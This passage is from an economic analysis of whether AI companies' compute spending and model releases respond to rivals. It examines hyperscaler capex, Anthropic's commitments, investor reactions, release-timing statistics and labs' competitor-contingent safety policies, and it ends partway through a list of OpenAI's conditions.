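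Amazon might have been catching up with its rivals, or its own orders might have improved. Alphabet raised its plan again in the same round of reports, so it isn't even clear who followed whom. These companies usually revise their forecasts every three months, within days of one another. If one took six weeks to respond to a rival, its response would come out in the next round and look simultaneous with the other companies' revisions.

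### Companies that held back

Oracle cut its capex by 21% in the year to May 2024, while the others were expanding, then tripled it the following year. By 2025 its capex had reached 58% of revenue, the highest ratio among its peers. Oracle may have been trying to catch up with competitors, but it also had a customer to build for. Press reports describe an agreement to supply OpenAI with $300 billion of compute over five years, which *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) classes as a reported contract with undisclosed terms. If that order explains much of Oracle's current building, Oracle is expanding to supply OpenAI and may not be responding to Amazon at all.

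Meta also spent less in 2023, then raised capex by 84% in 2025 and used more of its chips for frontier AI. It resembles the lagging firm in Doraszelski's model. That firm may work harder than the leader without reacting to it.

*Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) reports that Apple, the notable exception to the boom, now runs some of its AI on Google's chips. A company can therefore use AI compute without joining the race to build it, as long as another company will rent it out. xAI, by contrast, built a great deal of compute and then rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. The site still counts toward SpaceX's investment, although a rival lab now uses its chips.

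In a table of spending plans, Microsoft's $5 billion cut in October would also look like restraint, although late deliveries caused it.

Anthropic is the most useful case because its records show both early restraint and later spending. In 2024 and 2025 it spent less than half as much on compute as OpenAI did. Its annualized revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It signed large contracts with Amazon and Google in April, and reports put its compute bill at about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. Anthropic's sales rose first and its compute purchases followed, as they would under an independent plan.

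Anthropic had to buy some of the extra compute at short notice. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion under short-term commitments. Compute bought this way "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts, according to the prospectus quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This spending, together with $2.0 billion in charges for a donation program, turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Revenue still grew by 47% in three months, to $17 billion. Buying less compute in advance seems to have reduced Anthropic's profit without making it fall behind its rivals.

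### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic had about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases as of the November 2, 2026, filing, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, suggests that the high price of short-term compute may help explain why Anthropic is committing to so much in advance. A further amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion.

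Anthropic's compute commitments fall due over almost two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. About half of the total is due before the end of 2030. The company must therefore keep growing to pay for what it has ordered, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described planning around a low-growth forecast.

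Some of the total may never be spent. About $213.8 billion relates to arrangements that can be terminated or have conditions still to meet, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also mentions $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments outside the total. Depending on what one counts, the November 2 figure could be as low as $680 billion or as high as $1.07 trillion.

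The total also isn't comparable to annual capex. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion last quarter, but it has future purchase commitments of $924 billion and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations that have not yet started. Anthropic's commitments include about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. Some of Alphabet's purchases are probably for equipment that will serve Anthropic, so here too, adding the two companies' figures would count some hardware twice.

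About a quarter of the total is terminable or conditional, so Anthropic can cut back somewhat, but it would still owe most of the money even if OpenAI announced a large cut.

### How investors reacted to the October plans

Alphabet reported its third-quarter results on October 28. Revenue grew 25% and cloud revenue doubled, but free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion, and the company expected capex to "increase significantly" in 2027. Its shares fell as much as 13%. Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, puts the loss in market value at nearly $500 billion.

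The fall is more than twice what Alphabet plans to invest in all of 2026. Even if investors had decided that all of this year's capex was wasted, that would explain less than half of the fall. They must also have lowered their expectations for spending or sales in later years.

Investors had been more selective in April. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's shares fell sharply on its spending plans and Microsoft's slipped, but Alphabet's and Amazon's rose because their cloud businesses were growing strongly. In October, Alphabet's shares fell even though its cloud revenue had doubled. The selling spread to the rest of the Nasdaq 100 two days later, partly because the chipmaker Intel issued a weak forecast, so the wider fall was not a reaction to capex alone.

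The companies' next spending plans may be more revealing than the share prices. Amazon also told investors in October that it expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. If financing becomes harder, companies that already spend more than they earn, such as Oracle and Amazon, should be the first to cut. Microsoft still had positive free cash flow in the third quarter, so if it cut at the same time, the cause would more likely be matching rivals or a shared loss of confidence in demand than a lack of cash.

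### How shortages make spending rise together

Suppose chipmakers can supply 70% more chips this year than last, and every customer wants an even larger increase. If the chipmakers divide the supply in proportion to last year's purchases, each customer's purchases rise by 70%, even if none of them looks at what the others are doing.

Actual growth has been close to this figure. Epoch AI finds that hyperscaler capex has grown by a fairly steady 70% a year and that growth in Nvidia's AI sales also settled at about 70%. The similarity is weak evidence that supply determines how fast spending grows, because the hyperscalers buy so many of Nvidia's chips that the two rates would be close anyway.

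Data center builders also depend on the same few suppliers. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) lists Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC as the companies that receive most of the extra spending. If one of them runs short of memory or chips, most builders will face higher prices or later deliveries at about the same time. The suppliers are now investing more too. When their new factories open, their customers will be able to expand at the same time, which could again look like a race.

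Rising chip prices can make a lab's spending appear to match its rivals' growth when the lab is actually offsetting that growth by renting fewer chips. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of this year's roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices. If another lab responded to that rise by renting 10% fewer chips, its bill would still go up by 17%, because 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17.

A shortage of electricity also adds to spending, by pushing companies to arrange their own power supply. Anthropic's prospectus describes arrangements for dedicated power generation, which a company would not need if it could simply connect to the grid. If several companies have to build power plants for their data centers, capex will rise at all of them even if they install no more chips than planned.

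Shortages also encourage long contracts, because buyers want to order before the queue grows. Companies may then sign larger commitments because rivals have signed theirs, even if they don't care who has the better model. This is a response to rivals, but it would probably fade once supply caught up, while preemption for strategic reasons might continue.

### The compute that frontier labs do not use

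Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30%. Probably more than half of the total went to uses outside the five leading labs, such as recommending posts and advertisements, running freely downloadable models, and smaller AI developers' work.

Hyperscalers can therefore double their capital spending at the same time for reasons that have little to do with frontier labs. If Google's cloud customers and Meta's advertisers want more AI, both companies will build more data centers, even if their own labs keep the same number of chips.

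A lab can also expand by taking chips from other users, without anyone building an extra data center for it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled. Labs could step up their race this way for several years, and hyperscaler capex would reflect only part of it.

This room to expand will not last. Epoch AI describes two labs that together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow 33% faster than the total. They reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, the labs could grow little faster than the world's total compute, except by taking share from each other. Their total use of chips would follow capex more closely, but an extra chip for one lab would more often mean one fewer for the other.

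### Two readings of the same boom

Economists have drawn very different conclusions from the spending figures. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, treats the boom as a contest for a few dominant positions. In its account, companies invest too much because each counts the business it would take from rivals as a gain, even though the industry as a whole gains nothing when business moves from one company to another.

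In a small example of how this works, two companies invest a total of K billion dollars, earn revenue of 20·√K billion, and split it in proportion to what each has invested. Their joint profit is highest when K is 100 and revenue is 200. But if each has invested 50 and one adds another 10, its own revenue rises by 14.4 while total revenue rises by only 9.8. The difference comes out of its rival's revenue. Both have a reason to keep adding until they have invested 225 in total, by which point their joint profit has fallen from 100 to 75.

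Rungcharoenkitkul's dynamic model includes debt, forced sales of specialized equipment, and deals in which companies invest in their own customers. Using values from company accounts and disclosed deals, the model estimates investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times if customers buy little more when prices fall. The rush to commit early also makes a bust more likely. The BIS's annual report used a similar model to warn that the sector's investment could cost more than it earns, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*.

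The figure of 1.5 compares total investment with an ideal amount, so it does not give the slope b. In the small example, the two companies invest 2.25 times the efficient amount, yet if one of them then added a dollar, the other would cut its investment by about 20 cents. The BIS model also assumes that companies are in a contest and estimates from the data how much that matters, so it cannot test whether they are in one.

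Wachter and Wachter assume the opposite, that companies invest because AI has become more productive. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning is proportional to productivity. They then ask how large an increase in productivity would justify the spending.

The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If AI equipment loses 25% of its value a year and this spending just replaced the loss, they owned equipment worth 155/0.25, or $620 billion. Now suppose productivity rises by a factor M. The companies want equipment worth 620·M and still have 75% of the old stock, so they buy the rest in the first year. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the new stock. Wachter and Wachter set the total equal to capex from 2024 to 2027:

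620·M − 0.75·620 + 3·0.25·620·M = 2,452

The solution is M ≈ 2.7, so on this reading the companies are behaving sensibly if AI has become about 2.7 times as productive. About three-quarters of the $2,452 billion is forecast spending for 2026 and 2027, so the result depends heavily on those forecasts.

This calculation does not allow for reactions to rivals, because it treats the increase in productivity as a common shock. Wachter and Wachter also repeat it for each company, assuming that each expects to be the only survivor and ignores the others. The required increase is 2.0 times for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. The companies' starting points differ too much for the large factors to be read as a sign of racing. Amazon's 2022 capex included many warehouses, which lowers its factor, and Oracle started with very little.

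They acknowledge that a race could lead companies to invest more than the technology justifies, which would make 2.7 too high. The figure could also be too low if companies are holding back investment to protect monopoly profits. As a rough illustration, if the BIS figure is right and only two-thirds of the spending is efficient, putting $1,635 billion into the same equation gives an M of about 1.9. The same spending could therefore come from companies that expect a 2.7-fold gain and ignore their rivals, or from companies that expect a 1.9-fold gain and are racing. Distinguishing the two would require knowing what the companies expected AI to earn when they placed their orders.

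## How labs react to rival releases and to a rival's setback

A lab can bring forward the launch of a finished model by a few weeks, but a new data center may take years. If labs respond to one another, the response should therefore appear first in their products and release dates, and there is some evidence that it does. Cases where one rival's success or setback clearly changed another lab's compute plans are much harder to find.

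### The timing of releases

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* has the most detailed record of releases. It tracks sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from almost every company and easily switch between them. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, but exclude consumer products such as ChatGPT and the contracts that large companies negotiate privately.

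After its first month, the median frontier version on this marketplace loses half of its revenue share within twelve weeks. The paper counts a version as frontier if it ranks among the most capable 10% on sale when it appears. Newer models from rivals take about four-fifths of the share that a frontier version loses in its first year. But customers move gradually, and only about a third of the eventual shift happens within three weeks. A lab can therefore respond within a week of a rival's launch, before most of the customers it would lose have left.

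Anthropic may have been doing this. It had the highest revenue on the marketplace in 106 of 116 weeks, and its median frontier release came one week after a rival's. To judge how surprising that is, we need to know how often such a short gap would arise by chance. Thirty frontier versions appeared in those 116 weeks, 8 from Anthropic and 22 from other developers. If the other developers' releases fell at random, one would arrive every 116/22, or 5.3, weeks on average. On a randomly chosen date, the median time since the latest one would be

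5.3 × ln 2 ≈ 3.7 weeks

Anthropic's gap is much shorter than that, but it is based on only eight releases. If their timing were random, each would have a 17% chance of coming in the week after a rival's release, or 32% if launches in the same calendar week also count. For the median gap to be one week, roughly five of the eight must come that close, which has a probability of about 0.5% on the stricter count and 7% on the looser one. If some of the eight versions came out together and Anthropic had only four launch dates, the range is about 2% to 10%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but we cannot rule it out.

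A common cause could also shorten the gaps. Labs that receive a new generation of chips at about the same time may finish training at about the same time, and most labs probably avoid launching over the holidays. Measuring the gaps from Anthropic's releases to its rivals' next releases would help test this. If rivals release models soon after Anthropic as often as Anthropic does after them, either the labs share the same timing or they all respond to each other. If only Anthropic's releases come soon after a rival's, Anthropic is more likely to be responding.

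### A model in which labs take turns

The same paper models the race between two identical developers. Research advances every month whatever they do, and each developer decides whether to pay a fixed cost to release a version with the latest advances.

A tie is unattractive because a developer gains more market share by getting slightly ahead than it loses by falling slightly behind. The paper estimates that when three developers are level, each has 27% of the market. One that gets about three and a half months ahead raises its share to 46%, while one that falls equally far behind drops to 14%. In the model, the two developers therefore take turns leading and never release in the same month.

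In the model, if a release costs between 0.4% and 0.8% of a year's market revenue, each developer releases four to six times a year, one or two months after its rival. If it costs 4% to 6%, each releases a little more than once a year, five or six months after its rival. Between 1% and 3%, there is no stable pattern of this kind. Rivalry makes releases more frequent. At a cost of 0.6%, two developers that agreed to maximize their joint profit would each release three times a year instead of four.

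The model does not fit Anthropic's one-week gap very well, since two launches a week apart would usually fall in the same month. It also can't show whether rivalry affects compute, because in the model research advances at a fixed speed and developers choose only when to sell their progress.

The paper's estimates of customer demand suggest a reason for offsetting. Suppose each model's market share is proportional to its appeal. If a lab's model has an appeal of 1, its rival's has 2, and all other models together have 1, the lab has 25% of the market. Doubling its model's appeal would raise its share to 40%, a gain of 15 percentage points. If the rival's appeal were only 1, the same improvement would raise the lab's share from 33% to 50%, a gain of about 17 points. The lab's next improvement is slightly less valuable when its rival is stronger, so a setback to the rival makes it slightly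 more valuable. With the paper's estimates, this holds for any model with less than 68% of the market, and the largest share in the data is 47%.

A lab could therefore release a finished model sooner in response to a rival's launch and still have less reason to invest in the next one. The calculation leaves out other motives for investing, such as a belief that the first lab to reach some level of capability will keep its lead.

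Labs may also hurry because late releases get less attention. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) studied 66,935 models developers built on other companies' freely downloadable models. A model released a month later received roughly 3% fewer "likes" from users, and one released in a week with twice as many competing releases received about 5% fewer. These were mostly small projects, so the figures are weak evidence about frontier labs. If something similar applied to them, a lab would want to launch early but avoid the week of a rival's launch.

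### What labs did after a rival's success

Ordinary releases are poor tests of how labs react to rivals because they are so frequent. In the OpenRouter data, a model's share of revenue falls by about 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival model appears. It still falls by about 21% in the rare months without such a release, perhaps because customers are still moving to models that came out earlier. Bigger surprises are easier to study, but there have been only a few.

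Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and in April it merged its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind. Alphabet's capex stayed flat in 2023, although spending could have shifted from offices to AI chips within that total. Its capex rose in 2024, but so did Amazon's and Meta's, so the increase is weak evidence that the code red changed Alphabet's compute plans.

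The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that R1 roughly equaled OpenAI's o1 model in mathematics and science but cost customers less than a tenth as much. DeepSeek estimated the compute cost of training the underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. Investors took DeepSeek's figures as a sign that AI companies might need far fewer chips, although later analyses questioned those figures.

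The table compares share prices around R1's release with those around the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, which was made by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

| Share price or index | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
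| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |

In January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell much further than those of its largest customers, which is consistent with investors expecting those customers to buy fewer chips. But in early February, the customers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) were planning about $325 billion of capex for 2025, well above the 2024 level, and they ended up spending more than that. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

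This does not show that the companies ignored DeepSeek. Cheaper AI can lead people to use so much more of it that demand for chips rises. On OpenRouter, weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, even though their combined share of use fell from 64% to 23%. When total use grows this fast, a lab can lose share to a rival and still need more chips.

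R1 is also an awkward test of whether labs match their rivals, because the news was that a rival had spent very little. A lab might have cut its spending to match the rival's, or raised it to match the rival's models. The clearest response was a new kind of product. In August 2025, more than six months after R1, OpenAI released models that anyone could download. Taboga describes the release as partly a response to competition from free models.

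OpenAI declared its own code red in December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. GPT-5.2 came out about ten days later, too soon for OpenAI to have trained it from scratch in response. OpenAI's compute bill was due to rise steeply in 2026, but press reports had described its agreement with Oracle months before the code red. The code red may have changed how OpenAI divided its existing chips between research and customers, but OpenAI does not publish monthly figures for that division.

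Kimi K3 came out on July 16, 2026, at prices much closer to those of leading US models. Taboga suggests that investors saw it as another serious competitor rather than a cheaper technology, which would explain why other Chinese developers' shares fell most. The share prices are weak evidence either way, because companies were reporting earnings at the time, chip stocks were already falling, and the conflict between the United States and Iran had escalated again.

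Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days after Kimi K3 and overtook it on a widely used ranking. Google also introduced new models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some commentators think US labs keep finished models in reserve to respond to rival releases, but Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this.

If labs hold trained models in reserve to answer rival releases, rivalry could increase their compute without producing a visible reaction to any particular launch. A lab with a model in reserve has already paid to train it, so someone who looked for extra chip orders after each rival launch would find none. Even so, the lab might have bought fewer chips if it had no rivals.

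A lab also needs chips to serve the customers a launch attracts. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all. A lab that expects its next model to win customers therefore needs to order capacity well before the launch. This gives labs a reason to base compute orders on their own release plans, and perhaps on guesses about rivals' plans, long before any of those plans become public.

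Alphabet and Amazon raised their capex plans later in July, but both had strong demand for cloud computing, so there is little reason to think Moonshot caused the increases.

### Three setbacks in one summer

A setback to one lab could be a better test, because its cause may be unrelated to demand for AI or to technical progress. Three setbacks occurred in the summer of 2026, but they came close together and during several launches.

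| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 |
| June 12 | A US order leads Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 26 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners |
| July 1 | Anthropic starts to restore access to its models |
| July 8 | OpenAI has US clearance to release GPT-5.6 widely |
| July 16 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses a security incident that made it pause training |
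| July 24 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 |

The June 12 order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), it also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched off both models for every customer. Constantin's *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had been on the market for three days and led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every major benchmark. Rivals therefore faced a weaker Anthropic for 19 days, for a reason unrelated to demand.

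OpenAI went ahead with its next model, releasing GPT-5.6 to selected partners two weeks after the order. It planned at the time to make the model widely available within weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*. OpenAI may have hurried to win Anthropic's customers, but it may equally have kept to an existing schedule. We cannot tell which without knowing the launch date it had in mind before June 12. Prices do not settle the question either, because Euronews' *Anthropic's Fable 5 worth the price?* (2026) was already suggesting on the morning of June 12, before news of the order, that OpenAI might soon become cheaper.

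The order is also not a clean test, because it affected rivals directly. Other labs could reasonably expect the government to restrict their models next, and within two weeks it had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. McNeal (2026) reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Altman told staff officials would approve access "customer by customer". If another lab had delayed a launch in June, it would have looked like matching even if the lab was only preparing for a government review.

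The commercial shock was also fairly small. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, relays figures from the Financial Times and from Ramp, which handles payments for more than 70,000 US businesses. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July despite the order. In July, after Anthropic had restored access, Fable 5 made up only 8% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's models, compared with 28% for the older Opus 4.8. Most of Anthropic's business probably continued during the 19 days, so rivals had fewer customers to win than the headlines implied.

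*OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) reports that by August, OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic in spending by companies. The order may have contributed, and so may the price of Fable 5, which was much higher than that of GPT-5.6's top version. The wide release of GPT-5.6 probably contributed too, since OpenAI's annualized revenue jumped afterward.

The limited release of GPT-5.6 was a setback for OpenAI, but it gave Anthropic little time to respond. The preview reached about 20 partners, and the US Commerce Department had cleared a wide release by July 8, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's best models were still offline for the first five of the twelve days between the preview and the clearance. That left about a week in which Anthropic could sell its best models freely while OpenAI could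 not.

Neither government restriction took away a lab's chips. Anthropic could use the capacity it had set aside for Fable 5 to run other models or do research, and OpenAI could continue to train GPT-5.6's successor. The restrictions changed the rival's products but not its spending on compute, which is y in the reaction function. Even a perfectly measured response would therefore show how labs react when a competitor's product disappears, but not how they react when a competitor buys less compute.

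OpenAI's training pause is a better test of how rivals react to a setback, because it interrupted research itself. Altman said the security incident had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic released Opus 5 three days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, so it did not hold back a finished model, but the release does not show whether Anthropic slowed or sped up the training of its next one. Labs do not publish weekly training figures, and there is no public measurement of how any rival's research or compute orders changed during the pause.

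Rivals could also have reacted to the incident rather than the pause. A lab that saw a competitor's security fail might have stopped to check its own systems, which would have looked like matching the pause even if the lab did not care how fast OpenAI was training. A lab that learned of the pause only after it had ended could not have responded to it.

The pause was too short to reveal much in any case. If it lasted a week and a rival paused for half as long, the rival would have lost three or four days of training, which outsiders probably wouldn't notice. A short pause also barely changes who is ahead. In the OpenRouter data, when a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading developers, about two-thirds of its lead remains after six months and about two-fifths after a year. A lab that expected OpenAI to resume training within days would have had little reason to cancel a data center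 or order another one.

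## What the companies say, and safety promises that depend on rivals

The labs' behavior so far fits several explanations. Manski thought people's own accounts of their decisions could help in cases like this. But AI leaders have given different reasons for buying compute, and most stood to benefit from the reason they gave. The companies' written safety policies are more explicit about rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all stated that how strictly they guard against their models' dangers may depend on what other developers do.

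### Why leaders say they buy compute

Some of the best evidence that companies fear falling behind comes from a private email. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to chief executive Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about the gap between Google and Microsoft in training large models. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version of one Google model, even though Google had published the design. Nadella forwarded the email to Microsoft's finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI, and Microsoft invested $1 billion the following month. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

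A rival's lead probably caused this spending, since Scott was not writing for investors and Microsoft acted quickly. But Scott had also learned from Google's models what large models could do. Microsoft might have reacted similarly if a university had built them, in which case it was responding more to news about the technology than to a competitor.

In public statements, companies often cite both their rivals and their own plans. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that many companies might be building too much, but that the spending was still rational because a company that fell behind would be badly placed in the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. Sundar Pichai told Alphabet's investors the same month that investing too little was a much greater risk than investing too much. He reasoned partly that Google could use any spare equipment elsewhere in its business,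 which doesn't depend on what rivals do.

A small example shows why the reason matters. Suppose a company will need between 100 and 200 units of compute, with every amount in that range equally likely. If a missing unit costs as much as a spare one, the company should order 150. If a missing unit costs three times as much, it should order 175, because at that point the chance of needing another unit is 25%, and three times that equals the 75% chance of not needing it.

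A missing unit might cost three times as much as a spare one because customers would leave for a rival with room for them. If the rival cut back and those customers had nowhere else to go, a missing unit might cost no more than a spare one, and the company would match the rival's cut by ordering 150 instead of 175. But missing units might also cost three times as much because spare ones are cheap to reuse, as at Google. The company would then order 175 whatever its rival did. An executive in either position could truthfully tell investors that underinvesting was the greater risk.

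Other leaders talk mainly about their own customers. Andy Jassy told Amazon's investors in February 2025 that the company bought AI capacity only when it saw significant signs of demand. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic sizes its purchases to its expected revenue. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said Anthropic had to order compute a year or two before it knew what it would earn. If it committed to a trillion dollars of compute a year and its revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He also suspected that some rivals had not done this calculation.

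This is close to a pure independent plan. Anthropic's record up to the summer of 2026 supports Amodei's account, because the company's compute purchases followed its sales.

The remaining motive is a belief that more compute reliably produces better AI. Sam Altman wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources brings the same improvement. He also argued that the value of these improvements grows much faster than intelligence itself. If each tenfold increase multiplied a lab's revenue by 20, the lab should keep buying compute, because its revenue would grow faster than its costs. If each multiplied revenue by only five, buying more would eventually become unprofitable. A lab could make this calculation without knowing anything about its rivals.

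### How far to trust these explanations

Under US law, a company is liable for false statements of important facts in a stock-market prospectus. Forecasts on earnings calls have more protection, because a 1995 law shields them if the company adds suitable warnings, but it does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic's prospectus is therefore better evidence of what the company has ordered and how much it owes than a podcast is. It is less useful as evidence of motive, because the same liability encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, so a warning about competition does not mean that competition determined the budget.

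An executive who wants to build an enormous data center anyway can also tell investors, employees and safety critics that rivals have left no choice. Citing customer demand is useful too, because investors like to hear that somebody has already asked for the product. Court exhibits avoid some of these problems, but the parties choose which ones to publicize. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, OpenAI published a 2018 email in which Musk put the company's chance of remaining relevant alongside Google at zero without billions of dollars a year. The email is genuine, but it also helped OpenAI defend its decision to raise money from investors.

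Statements that are awkward for the speaker, such as Zuckerberg's concession that companies might be overbuilding, deserve more weight. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, made another in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that Anthropic can influence other companies' safety practices more if it leads, but conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He did not explain how. Rivals might work harder to catch up, or they might learn from Anthropic's research, and only the first clearly counts as matching.

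### How Anthropic changed its promise

Safety policies are better evidence than interviews in one respect, because a company has to decide in advance how it would respond to particular actions by a rival. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Even that promise had an exception. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

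Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, made the exception the general approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates measures the company expects to take whatever its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this scenario has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

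An appendix contains three *competitor-contingent commitments*, which are safety promises whose force depends on what rival developers do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it must delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic in the lead.** It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, development and deployment, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
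| **Competitors have strong safety measures.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | For its own highly capable models, it will at least equal those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge | Yes, development and deployment, until it does |
| **General upleveling.** It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost or effort | It will make a significant effort to reach or exceed that standard | Not necessarily |

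The promise to delay while in the lead may expire before the safety work is finished. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead, needs nine months to show that a model is safe, and considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. If its rivals continue at their usual speed, it has to wait four months and may then proceed with less than half of the work done.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful. If four competitors were close to such a model, and each independently had an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, there would be a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that all four could make one. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they all could, so a secretive competitor could prevent the promise from taking effect even if its safeguards were excellent.

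Neither promise to delay applies when Anthropic is level with a single careless rival, which is roughly the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic must still publish reports on its models' risks. If it decides that industry-wide risk is high but justifies going ahead partly because other developers are creating risk anyway, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires it to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use rivals as an excuse, but they do not require it to stop.

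Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, and on December 2, 2026, it still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. The three commitments are the same, but their reach has changed because Anthropic has redefined "highly capable". Under version 3.1, a model counted if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research had plausibly made AI progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which a normal year's progress is equivalent to nine times as much compute, so a year at double the rate would equal 81 times as much.

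Suppose progress would have slowed by half without AI's help, but AI keeps it steady. This could have counted as a doubling under version 3.1, but it does not under version 3.4, because Anthropic wants to identify the point at which AI research starts to speed itself up dramatically. That aim is reasonable, but the change means both promises to delay may take effect later than they would have in April.

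Another revision, made in April, works in the opposite direction by adding that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the commitments do not cover. Anthropic described this as a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that in November the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei described Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, so a lab may hold back even without a binding promise.

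### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals directly with a less careful rival. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only under four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
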